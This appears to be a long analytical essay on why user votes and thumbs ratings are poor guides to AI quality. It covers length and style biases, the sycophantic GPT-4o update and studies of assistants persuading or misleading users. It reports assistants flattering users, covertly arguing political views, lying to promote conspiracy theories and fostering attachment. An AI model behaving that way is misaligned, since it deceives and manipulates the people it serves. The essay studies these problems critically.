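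Relying on the company's default also makes less sense when its interests differ from the user's. When OpenAI removed the router for free users, it said that they preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo attributed the change to cost-cutting in its headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Both reasons may be true. If so, free users who assumed that OpenAI had picked the best model for them were relying on a decision based partly on what the model cost to run.

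## How length, formatting, confidence and agreement sway choices

Length, headings, a confident tone and agreement with users' own views also affect which response they choose. These features are part of the response itself, unlike position or a default, so a user can have a good reason to care about them. This makes it harder to tell when a choice based on one of them is a mistake.

### When liking a feature is a mistake

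One way to tell a preference from an error is to ask whether the user would make the same choice after learning what the feature does and doesn't indicate. Suppose one user picks a response with headings because it is easier to read, and another picks a confident response because they take confidence as proof of accuracy. The first user would still want headings after learning that they have nothing to do with accuracy. The second wants accuracy but has a false belief about how to get it, so they would presumably lose interest in confidence after learning that the assistant sounds just as sure when it is wrong.

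Some cues, such as confidence, are partly informative. Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time, and sounds confident in 80% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. A confident answer is then right 63% of the time, so it makes sense to lean slightly towards confidence but not to treat it as proof. If training on users' choices makes the assistant sound confident in 95% of both right and wrong answers, a confident answer is right only 60% of the time, the same as its answers overall, and confidence no longer helps users pick the right one.

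Choices that favor praise are harder to interpret. A student who picks the flattering review of an essay may just like a friendly tone, and would still like it after learning that the tone doesn't depend on the essay's quality. But if the student wants to hear that the essay is good, the praise loses most of its value once they learn that the assistant praises every essay.

Most of the available evidence statistically links features of responses to votes. It shows what people chose, but not whether they would choose it again with better information.

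### How style control works

Style control is Arena's best-known attempt to separate the content of answers from their presentation. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the five-step method.

1. Measure each answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words), and count its headings, bold phrases and list items.
2. For each feature, subtract B's figure from A's and divide by the sum of the two. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.
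3. Rescale the differences so that one unit is a standard deviation, a typical amount of variation for that feature.
4. Add these differences to the Bradley–Terry regression, which estimates a score for each model and a weight for each feature at the same time.
5. Rank the models by their scores alone, as if every pair of answers had the same style.

With length as the only feature, *z* for the rescaled difference in length and *γ* for its weight, the formula becomes:

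P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*d* + *γz*)))

LMSYS estimated a weight of 0.249 for length and no more than 0.031 for lists, headings or bold text. If two models were equally good, the one whose answer was one standard deviation longer would therefore win about 56% of the time.

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes when A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and in 54% when the two answers are equally long. In log-odds, A's lead is about 0.41 in the first case and 0.16 in the second. The regression attributes the difference of 0.25 to length, so only the remaining 0.16 counts toward A's score. If A's answers are usually longer, A will drop in the ranking.

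The regression can separate a preference for long answers from a preference for the models that write them because each model's answers vary in length. If each model's answers were all one length, the two preferences would be almost impossible to tell apart.

### How rankings changed

In the 2024 analysis, controlling for all four features lowered Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places. Arena made style control the default view of its leaderboard in May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. It publishes rankings for text, images, search and documents, both with and without the adjustment.

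Changes in rank can look large because many models have similar scores. On 22 November 2026, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth on the text leaderboard of Arena (2026), so the first should beat the fifteenth about 55% of the time. At the 2024 weight, one standard deviation of length corresponds to 43 points. A modest adjustment could therefore move a model past a dozen others with little change in how often it wins.

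In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and tone to the features LMArena controls for, using an AI model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes and negative ones in 78%. When LMArena controlled for tone and emoji as well as style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings and Claude 3.7 rose. Meta had entered the Llama model without making clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", as LMArena put it in a statement quoted by Willison (2025).

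The effect of tone in these figures may partly reflect correctness. Very negative answers beat negative ones in 65% of votes, which would be strange if people were reacting only to tone. LMArena's example of a negative answer gets a simple puzzle wrong, saying that a girl has seven sisters when she has one. Its example of a very negative answer correctly dismisses a question about moving Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge as nonsense. Two examples can't settle whether correctness contributes to the result.

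The newest figures come from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports how the site's own style control changed its leaderboard of 112 models on 27 July 2026.

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
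| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

The adjusted ranking will be more believable to someone who expects GPT-5.3 to be better than Mistral Medium. But it still places Gemini 2.5 Flash well above Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though Pro scores much higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability.

The size of the shifts depends on what counts as style. In a separate analysis of Compar:IA's votes, Zilinskas and colleagues found that controlling for formatting alone raised GPT-5.3 by 18 places in the ranking. Also controlling for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure raised it by 43, and moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. There is no obvious place to stop adding features. Most people would call bold text style, but varied vocabulary may come from a more specific answer. Varied vocabulary was also more strongly linked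 with winning in this analysis than bold text was.

### The objection that style control removes quality

Style control can penalise a model for giving better answers. Suppose users care only about whether a set of instructions covers every step, and covering every step makes an answer one standard deviation longer. Complete answers beat incomplete ones 60% of the time. The regression has no measure of completeness, so it attributes this advantage to length, at 0.41 in log-odds per standard deviation, and subtracts it from the lead of any model that usually gives complete answers. The adjusted ranking would place that model level with one that leaves steps out, even though users were right to prefer it.

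LMSYS acknowledged in 2024 that a longer answer may also be a better one, for example when a model explains its reasoning step by step. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the models people prefer on Compar:IA also use more formatting, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because good models organise their answers well or because formatting wins votes for mediocre models.

Some evidence suggests that users like formatting that is useful for the task. Responses with more code blocks had 13% higher odds of winning when the user asked for code and 6% lower odds when the user asked for a piece of writing. These figures are exploratory because keyword rules sorted the prompts by task, and nobody had checked those rules on these votes.

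Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. After controlling for length and language, one standard deviation more bold text raised a response's odds of winning by 15.8% when the user voted after a single message, but by only 3.1% when they voted after several. For varied vocabulary, which a user notices only by reading, the figure fell only from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps bold text wins over users who are skimming and matters less once they have spent time with the answers. If so, part of its appeal depends on users not knowing the answers well. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so those who continued may have already differed from those who stopped.

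Zilinskas and colleagues also found that adjusted rankings agreed no better than raw ones with tests of ability that don't involve votes. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after controlling for formatting, and 0.635 after controlling for everything. Controlling for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven tests, though each of these differences could be due to chance.

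This mildly supports the objection. Mathematics and coding tests give no marks for a well-organised chat answer, so if formatting were unrelated to ability, removing credit for it should have brought the ranking closer to those tests. Instead, the ranking moved slightly further away, which suggests that more capable models also format more and that style control removes some of the credit they deserve. The comparison covers at most 38 models and leaves out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium.

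Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and adjusted rankings. Someone choosing an assistant to talk to probably wants the raw ranking, since they will read the answers as the model writes them. A programmer whose software strips out the formatting before anyone sees it has more use for the adjusted one. To settle how much of formatting's appeal is bias, researchers would need an experiment that varies the presentation at random and keeps the content fixed.

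### When shorter answers win

People don't always favour longer answers. Copilot Arena let programmers highlight code, describe a change, and choose between two edited versions. In over 3,000 votes on six models, they tended to prefer models that wrote shorter responses. A programmer has to check every changed line, so extra length creates more work here than in a chat. But with six models, the result could also mean that the best ones happened to write less, as Copilot Arena acknowledges.

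More recent chat votes also show a weaker preference for length than votes from 2024 did. *The State of HUMAINE*, a study by the research recruitment company Prolific, had 23,707 people in Britain and the United States compare 51 models. Wordier answers did slightly worse than concise ones. On Compar:IA, one standard deviation of extra length raised the odds of winning by 8.3% overall, but by 44.6% for answers below the median length and 6.3% for those above it. Assistants may now write so much that users gain little from another paragraph, whereas in 2024 shorter answers more often left out something users needed.

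The weights can also differ between products run by the same company. In August 2025, Arena left style control off by default for its search leaderboard because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that controls for loading time as well as length and formatting. But users can reasonably prefer a faster model, so a ranking that controls for speed measures something narrower than which model they would rather use.

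### Confidence and unnoticed errors

Accuracy is harder for users to judge than length or formatting. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) took 5,240 votes from Chatbot Arena and had an AI model, GPT-4-Turbo, rate the responses on 29 properties, including severe, moderate and minor errors. They then estimated how often a response would win if it did better on one property and equally well on the rest. A response with fewer severe errors would win 63% of the time, compared with 52% for moderate errors and 49% for minor ones, so people chose as if minor errors didn't matter.

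GPT-4-Turbo judged the same pairs, and errors affected its choices more, at 76% for severe errors and 58% for moderate ones. The comparison somewhat favors the model because it had also labeled the errors. Still, four members of the research team checked those labels and agreed with 85% of them.

People may have missed the errors, or noticed them and not cared, and the votes don't show which. A user can reasonably overlook a wrong date in a birthday poem, but not a wrong drug dose. Researchers could investigate by pointing out the errors and asking people to choose again.

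Admitting limits was also among the three response properties voters liked least in all nine groups of prompts that Li and colleagues highlight. Part of this dislike is reasonable, since a response that says it can't help is often unhelpful. But a reward model trained on these votes may learn to give lower scores to responses that admit doubt, even when the doubt is warranted.

Prolific found something similar in newer votes. When a response's confidence better matched the model's knowledge, its odds of winning were about 9% lower per standard deviation, so a difference of one standard deviation would reduce an even chance of winning to 48%. AI judges scored how well the two matched, and they may have confused careful hedging with vagueness, which people have good reason to dislike. The effect is small, but it works against using votes to teach an assistant to be honest about uncertainty.

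In July 2026, Arena began to measure accuracy directly. It extracted more than two million factual claims from responses and had AI agents check them on the web. In ordinary chat, responses made five checkable claims on average, and 87% of the claims were true. If errors were spread evenly, about half of responses with five claims would contain at least one false claim. The real share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in hard questions. Few voters are likely to check five claims before they vote.

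Arena found only a weak positive correlation across models between winning votes and being accurate. Most of the top models by votes lost points as Arena gave more weight to accuracy. This doesn't show that voters prefer falsehoods, because models chosen for being at the top of one list will usually rank lower on another that is only loosely related to it. A model can also score well for accuracy by refusing to say anything informative, which voters rightly dislike. But because the correlation is weak, developers can't use votes as a substitute for fact-checking.

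Arena's view of style here differs from the one behind style control. Arena says that rewarding style isn't wrong, since communicating well is part of a good answer. Its deeper worry is that style can hide errors. On this view, a developer should look for the errors themselves instead of penalising bold text that might conceal them. That seems the better approach where a claim can be checked, but it doesn't help with advice or opinions.

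### Agreement and flattery

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Among the votes that Li and colleagues studied, 388 followed prompts in which the user expressed an opinion. In those votes, people liked responses that supported the user's opinion even more than responses that were informative or well formatted. Some of those opinions were presumably correct, so people who prefer supportive responses are not always favoring sycophancy.

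Prolific tried to measure flattery separately from usefulness, again using scores from AI judges. A response that was one standard deviation more sycophantic than its rival had 33% higher odds of winning. After adjusting for which models wrote the responses, the increase was 12%, which would raise an even chance of winning to 53%. By the same measure and with the same adjustment, doing more to achieve the user's goal raised the odds by 28%. Flattery therefore won some votes, but people cared more about substance.

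Prolific says the figure dropped from 33% to 12% because weak models happened to be sycophantic. This is puzzling, because if models that usually lose flatter more, flattery should look less popular, not more. The drop would make more sense if some models that people liked for other reasons also flattered them more. Either way, the lower figure better reflects how people respond to flattery itself.

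An effect of this size hardly changes a leaderboard. When Prolific adjusted its ranking for sycophancy, length and unjustified confidence, the new ranking correlated at 0.99 with the old one. The effect could matter much more in training, where the developer repeatedly adjusts the assistant to score well. On Prolific's figures, an assistant that became three standard deviations more sycophantic would gain as much as one that became 1.4 standard deviations better at achieving users' goals. This assumes that people never tire of flattery, which is doubtful, but sycophancy is surely easier to increase. If every company increased it, a leaderboard would not show the change, because it only compares assistants with each other. Prolific found no sign that newer models are more sycophantic than older ones.

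### The GPT-4o update

A GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows how users' ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released it over two days, 24 and 25 April, and had noticed a problem by Sunday 27 April. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

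According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own, including the reward based on thumbs ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings can favour agreeable responses. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI didn't report how much each change contributed, so its account doesn't show that the thumbs data alone caused the problem.

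A simplified example shows how adding a useful signal can have this effect. Suppose a critical review of a student's essay scores 0.6 on the main reward and 0.2 on the thumbs data, while a flattering review scores 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs data make up 20% of the total, the critical review scores 0.52 and the flattering one 0.48, so training favours criticism. If the developer raises that weight to 30% and the ratings stay the same, the totals are reversed and training favours flattery.

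Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour showed no cause for concern, and users seemed to like the new version in A/B tests. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy that could have confirmed this. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

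The A/B tests were a poor check on this problem because they measured thumbs ratings, among other things. A model trained to earn more thumbs-ups should get more of them whether it becomes more useful or more flattering. OpenAI also looked at side-by-side choices and usage figures, which could have had the same weakness if users who enjoyed the flattery chose the flattering answers and kept chatting.

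The users in those tests may well have liked what they saw. OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A user can enjoy being told that a business plan is brilliant and rate the answer highly months before finding out whether the plan works.

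## When the choice is made too early or the assistant changes the preference

A user who rates an assistant's praise for a business plan before trying the plan has judged the praise too early. A developer who waits until the plan has succeeded or failed will get a better-informed rating. If a year of such praise leaves the user wanting an assistant that never criticises, the assistant has changed what the user wants. Waiting doesn't solve this problem, because the later rating comes from someone the assistant has already influenced.

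### A better design that users rated lower

In a Microsoft Research experiment, users gave the better of two designs the lower ratings (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026, *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*). In the experiment, 297 workers each wrote two briefs with help from GPT-5.3, the first about a four-day week for city employees and the second about hybrid work at a client company. For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants used an interface that made them plan before the AI wrote a draft. They answered questions about who would read the brief and what the reader should take from it, and were then offered a choice of analyses, structures and points to address. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window beside the document. Everyone used the ordinary window for the second brief.

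Another AI model, GPT-5.4, scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities. The planning group scored 0.089 higher on average for the first brief and 0.070 higher for the second, when they no longer had the planning panels. Yet on five-point scales, they rated the AI's helpfulness 0.342 lower and their own sense of control 0.251 lower.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the AI judge agreed only moderately with people. Human raters scored 107 of the briefs and gave the planning group a larger advantage on the first brief. Their estimate was 0.440, or 15% of the distance between the lowest and highest possible scores, compared with 3% for the AI judge. But the human raters saw headings and lists, which the researchers had removed from the AI judge's copies, and the planning group's briefs had more of them.

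Three days later, the researchers asked participants what they had written about. In the planning group, 64.6% remembered the topic of the first brief, compared with 45.6% of the others. For the second brief, it was 54.4% and 38.0%. A little over half of those who had written the briefs answered, 159 people in all. Similar shares of each group answered, but those who did may have differed from those who didn't. After statistical adjustment, planning multiplied the odds of remembering the first topic by about five, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 21. The scoring also gave credit to people who mixed up the two topics. Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study (publicly commit to their analyses before collecting the data), which made it easier for chance results to look meaningful.

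A company that compared the two interfaces by their helpfulness ratings would have dropped the planning panels. Each participant rated only the version they had used, just after doing the extra work and before anyone had responded to the brief. They could not know what they would have written in the other interface. Their ratings therefore reflected all the effort of planning but little of its benefit.

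The planning group took considerably longer on the first brief, at 27.84 minutes compared with 16.35 for the others. At the study's pay rate of £20 an hour, the extra 11 and a half minutes are worth about £3.80. That could be worth paying for a proposal that decides a contract, but few people would pay it to make a routine memo 3% better. Among the participants who complained about the tool, one wanted to refine earlier choices, and others needed more time to learn how to use it. These are good reasons to give a tool a lower rating, regardless of how it affects the quality of the writing.

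The extra time looks more worthwhile when the second brief is taken into account. Both groups spent just under 11 minutes on it, and those who had planned before wrote clearer instructions to the AI and got a better result. But they wrote it in the same session as the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether the habit would last until the following week.

### Impulsive and considered preferences

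People can also keep using something they would, on reflection, rather use less. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, give the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. Refilling it could make things worse, though refilling a bowl of salad would probably be fine.

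Their model describes someone looking through a stream of posts or videos. The user's considered self gets an average value *v* from each item while still interested, but gives up *W*, the value of doing something else. After each item, this self stays interested with probability *q*. The user's impulsive self wants one more item with probability *p*, and when it does, the user carries on regardless of what the considered self wants. On average:

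Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

In each formula, the part with *q* covers the items the considered self wants, and the part with *p* covers the items the user consumes after that. The considered self can foresee this and stays away if the net value of a visit would be negative.

Suppose *v* is 1.5 and *W* is 1. Each wanted item then gives the user a net gain of 0.5, and each unwanted item gives a net loss of 1.

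| Version | Wanted items per visit | Unwanted items per visit | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| More worthwhile (*q* = 0.857, *p* = 0) | 7 | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |
| More tempting (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.667) | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.5 |
| Even more tempting (*q* = 0.8, *p* = 0.75) | 5 | 3 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

A developer who sees sessions grow from five items to seven can't tell whether the net value has risen to 3.5 or fallen to 0.5. If the developer keeps making the stream more tempting, sessions will keep getting longer until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, so the failure comes from mistaking use for preference rather than from greed.

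Tempting items may also be more valuable, so temptation isn't always bad for the user. If *v* in this example rises by 0.8 for each unit of *p*, the net value climbs to 3.5 at *p* = 0.5 and then declines. Session length keeps growing until *p* reaches about 0.86, where the net value is zero. Longer sessions are a good sign only until the net value peaks, but the developer can't see where that happens.

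The model fits chat assistants best when people use them to pass the time. An assistant that ends every answer by offering to do one more thing may appeal to the impulsive self, but a programmer who needs a bug fixed will usually leave once the code works. The model also rests on the debatable assumption that the considered self's preferences are the real ones. Some people make plans that are too strict, and an unplanned hour of conversation might be the best part of their evening.

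### Liking an assistant less and wanting it more

First impressions can be misleading even when a user is not acting on impulse. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to form a relationship. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and each participant had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks.

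After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people found the friendly versions less engaging than they had at first and the cold ones more so. They never found the friendly versions noticeably more helpful. A vote on the first day would therefore have overstated the friendly versions' advantage nearly threefold, though it would still have picked the versions that people found more engaging a month later.

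People's attachment grew in the meantime. Each week, they reported feeling about 2 points sadder when the conversations ended, and this sadness rose faster with the friendly versions. Those versions also made people want to seek AI companionship more in future. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while enjoying it less.

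Kirk and colleagues classified 23.0% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a quarter of people would fit this description if liking and wanting each went up or down at random. The comparison between versions is more convincing, since about one more person fit it for every 23 who got a friendly version instead of a cold one. However, much of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so the study's ending may have caused some of it.

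Growing attachment isn't necessarily unhealthy, since people also become more attached to each other after the novelty wears off. But these participants felt less understood as the weeks went on, particularly with the friendly versions. Their emotional and social health was also not detectably better with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. If participants had then chosen an assistant to keep, some might have picked a friendly one because a month of use had made them want it, even though they enjoyed it less than at the start.

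### Ratings given before regret

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for conversations in which Claude might give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over personal decisions. Such conversations were rare. A severe risk of false beliefs, for example, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand. Among more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. This pattern was consistent across subjects.

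In a few conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Some users had apparently come to believe something false, and their ratings were still above average. Others had sent a message that Claude drafted, often to a partner or relative, and then felt that it didn't sound like them. Users who had acted against their values in this way gave ratings well below average. This is partly a result of the method, because the researchers often identified these cases by the user's regret. Still, it suggests that a later rating helps only if the user finds out what went wrong, since users who still believe something false have no reason to lower their rating.

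These data don't show that users prefer harmful answers to good ones, because each rating covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. On 360 prompts designed to elicit these problems, choosing the responses that the reward model scored highest did little to reduce the problems, but it didn't increase them much either, which is better than the thumbs ratings alone would suggest.

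### Which version of the user should judge

If an assistant can change what people want, its developer has to decide whether to count their approval before or after the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. Suppose the assistant had learned in training that calming her worries about her health satisfied her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice is now content, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

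One option is to judge each action by what the user wants at the time, which is roughly how recommendation systems trained on clicks work. Carroll and colleagues show how this can go wrong, using the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw one. The first one scores −100 because Bob hates it. After that he is a conspiracy theorist, and each further one scores 100. The total is positive from the third one on, so a system that maximises the total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

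Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him in this case, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. A therapy chatbot trained on what a new patient approves of might encourage unhealthy ways of thinking that the patient would otherwise have come to question. Judging by the user's final preferences instead would reward the assistant for making the user easy to please, as with Alice.

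Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. Each one either rewards influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Planning only a short way ahead removes some incentives to influence users but can create others. They also point out that the same scores can describe influence that most people would welcome, as when Bob dislikes classical music until an assistant plays him some and he comes to love it. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores which changes to avoid.

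The problem is smaller in practice than these examples suggest, because a user's earlier and later preferences often agree. For example, a programmer who has used an assistant for a month still wants code that runs. Carroll and colleagues also note that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even though they have no theory of how to do it. Their argument shows that training can reward an assistant for influencing people, but not how much assistants influence them.

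### How far assistants change opinions

A writing assistant can influence its users without addressing them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unaided, while others used a GPT-3-based assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, and they could accept its words by pressing Tab. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to suggest text supporting either the view that social media is good or the view that it is bad, even if the writer had already argued the opposite.

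People's posts moved towards the assistant's side, and so did their answers to a later survey about their own opinions. The convenience of pressing Tab could explain the change in the posts, but not the change in the survey answers, which people gave without the assistant. They may have learned new arguments, or inferred their opinion from what they had just written. The survey came in the same session, so the change may not have lasted. Whether or not it did, a developer who trained on the accepted suggestions would have treated the assistant's opinion as the user's.

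Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran a much longer trial with 3,160 registered voters in three American states, reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. After participants had used a specially built chatbot for four weeks, the researchers divided them at random. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. Some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

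| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for paying everyone $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Margin of error for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the sentences naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

The covert chatbot's 1-point effect is too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that 40% of its users never encountered the topic, even though the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But this explains only part of the gap, because adjusting for the people who never heard an argument raises the effect from 0.034 to just 0.068.

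Timing also favoured the open conversation, because participants gave their opinion immediately after it but might have encountered a covert argument weeks earlier. In a separate test with the same participants, a chatbot that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations at first and 0.101 three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at a similar rate, it would still be several times larger than that of the covert arguments.

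Covert persuasion also made users like the chatbot slightly less. Their willingness to recommend it and their inclination to keep using it were each 0.113 standard deviations lower. They didn't send detectably fewer messages, so a company that looked only at usage could have missed the effect. But the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, which would tend to hide any decline in use.

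The trial is reassuring about hidden attempts to change people's minds on one political question, but less so about influence present in every answer. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations. A flattering or companion-like manner can affect all of a user's conversations, and it might change what the user likes in an assistant.

### Telling learning from manipulation

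An assistant that teaches people something will also change their later choices. Suppose a student who used to pick flattering reviews of their essays now picks critical ones because they noticed that criticism raises their marks. Another student switches from critical reviews to flattering ones because the assistant falsely said that examiners care only about style. The log would show a change in both cases. A developer who kept relying on both students' original preferences would protect the second from the effect of a falsehood but ignore what the first had learned.

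Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can examine and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. By this standard, the covert chatbot was at least partly manipulative even if all its arguments were sound, because users didn't know it had instructions to argue with them. The open conversation changed far more minds and was also much easier to recognise as an attempt to persuade.

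Much of AI's persuasive power seems to come from supplying information. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters, mainly because it produced more information faster. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match it. People who change their minds because they have more information may well be learning, if the information is true.

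Users are poor judges of whether an assistant is misleading them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI was free to lie, and it moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions. People rated it as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the conspiracy, so a developer who used those ratings to choose an assistant would have picked the misleading one.

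Sharma and colleagues suggest judging the influence by whether it made the user's beliefs less accurate, and whether the user's judgments and actions still fit their own values. Someone who stops navigating by the stars after getting GPS has changed their behaviour and lost a skill, but is no worse off by this standard. Accuracy is the easiest part to check. To check the rest, somebody has to decide what the user's own values are, and the assistant may have changed those too.

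If a preference changed because of false claims, correcting those claims should undo the change. Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of promoting a conspiracy theory. The student who was misled about examiners would presumably go back to critical reviews on learning the truth, while the one whose marks had improved would have no reason to change. Corrections are less useful when a user has become attached to a friendly assistant, because the user may know that its feelings are simulated and still miss it. The developer then has to decide, as with Alice, whether to go by what the user wants now or what they wanted before they used the assistant.

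## Which users and which choices are missing from the record

Users never rate most AI answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Copilot Arena collected 11,604 votes from 4.5 million suggestions.

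Low response rates can bias the results as well as make them less precise, because the people who click aren't a random sample. Some users rate everything and others never do. Someone fixing an urgent bug has less time to rate an answer than someone asking for a limerick, and a terrible answer may be more likely to prompt a click than an adequate one.

### Approval of 32% when 70% are pleased

Suppose an assistant pleases 700 of 1,000 users and annoys the other 300. If 2% of the pleased users and 10% of the annoyed ones click a feedback button, the developer gets 14 approvals and 30 complaints, which is a 32% approval rate even though 70% of users were pleased.

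If the developer knew the response rates, it could divide each count by its rate to get the true numbers, 14/0.02 = 700 and 30/0.10 = 300. But the log contains only the 44 clicks and the total number of users, and many pairs of response rates fit those numbers.

| Pleased users | Pleased users who click | Annoyed users who click |
|---|---|---|
| 318 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 500 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 700 | 2% | 10% |
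| 900 | 1.6% | 30% |

Every row produces 14 approvals and 30 complaints. Without assumptions about the 956 silent users, the developer knows only that between 1.4% and 97% of users were pleased.

Annoyed users may not always be more likely than pleased users to rate a response. Sharma and colleagues report that 75.7% of ratings in a sample of Claude's thumbs data from October 2024 were positive. That would mean about 94% of users were pleased if annoyed users were five times as likely to rate, but only about 61% if pleased users were twice as likely to.

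In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tested several corrections on simulated clicks. They started with 10,232 AI responses, 62.5% of which GPT-4 had scored as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating on a bad response as on a good one. The raw approval rate was 26%. Weighting by each topic's response rate raised it only to 38%, because this corrects for some topics attracting more clicks but not for annoyed users clicking more within a topic.

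The researchers' best method gave an estimate of 55%, with an uncertainty range of 38% to 72%. It assumed that pleased users click roughly 7% of the time and annoyed users roughly two and a half times as often, with some leeway around both figures. This was a favourable test, since 7% was also the average rate for pleased users in the simulation. The correction can make the estimate worse if its assumptions are wrong. When the researchers made both groups equally likely to click, the same method was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the raw average was off by only 2.5.

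A more dependable approach is to pick users at random and press them to answer. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked participants for feedback on each completed analysis and received 96 submissions from 111 conversations. Ordinary users would surely cooperate less than people who had joined a study. But if 86 of 100 randomly chosen users answered and 60 of them were pleased, then between 60 and 74 of the 100 must be pleased, whatever the other 14 thought.

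### Complaints inside the conversation

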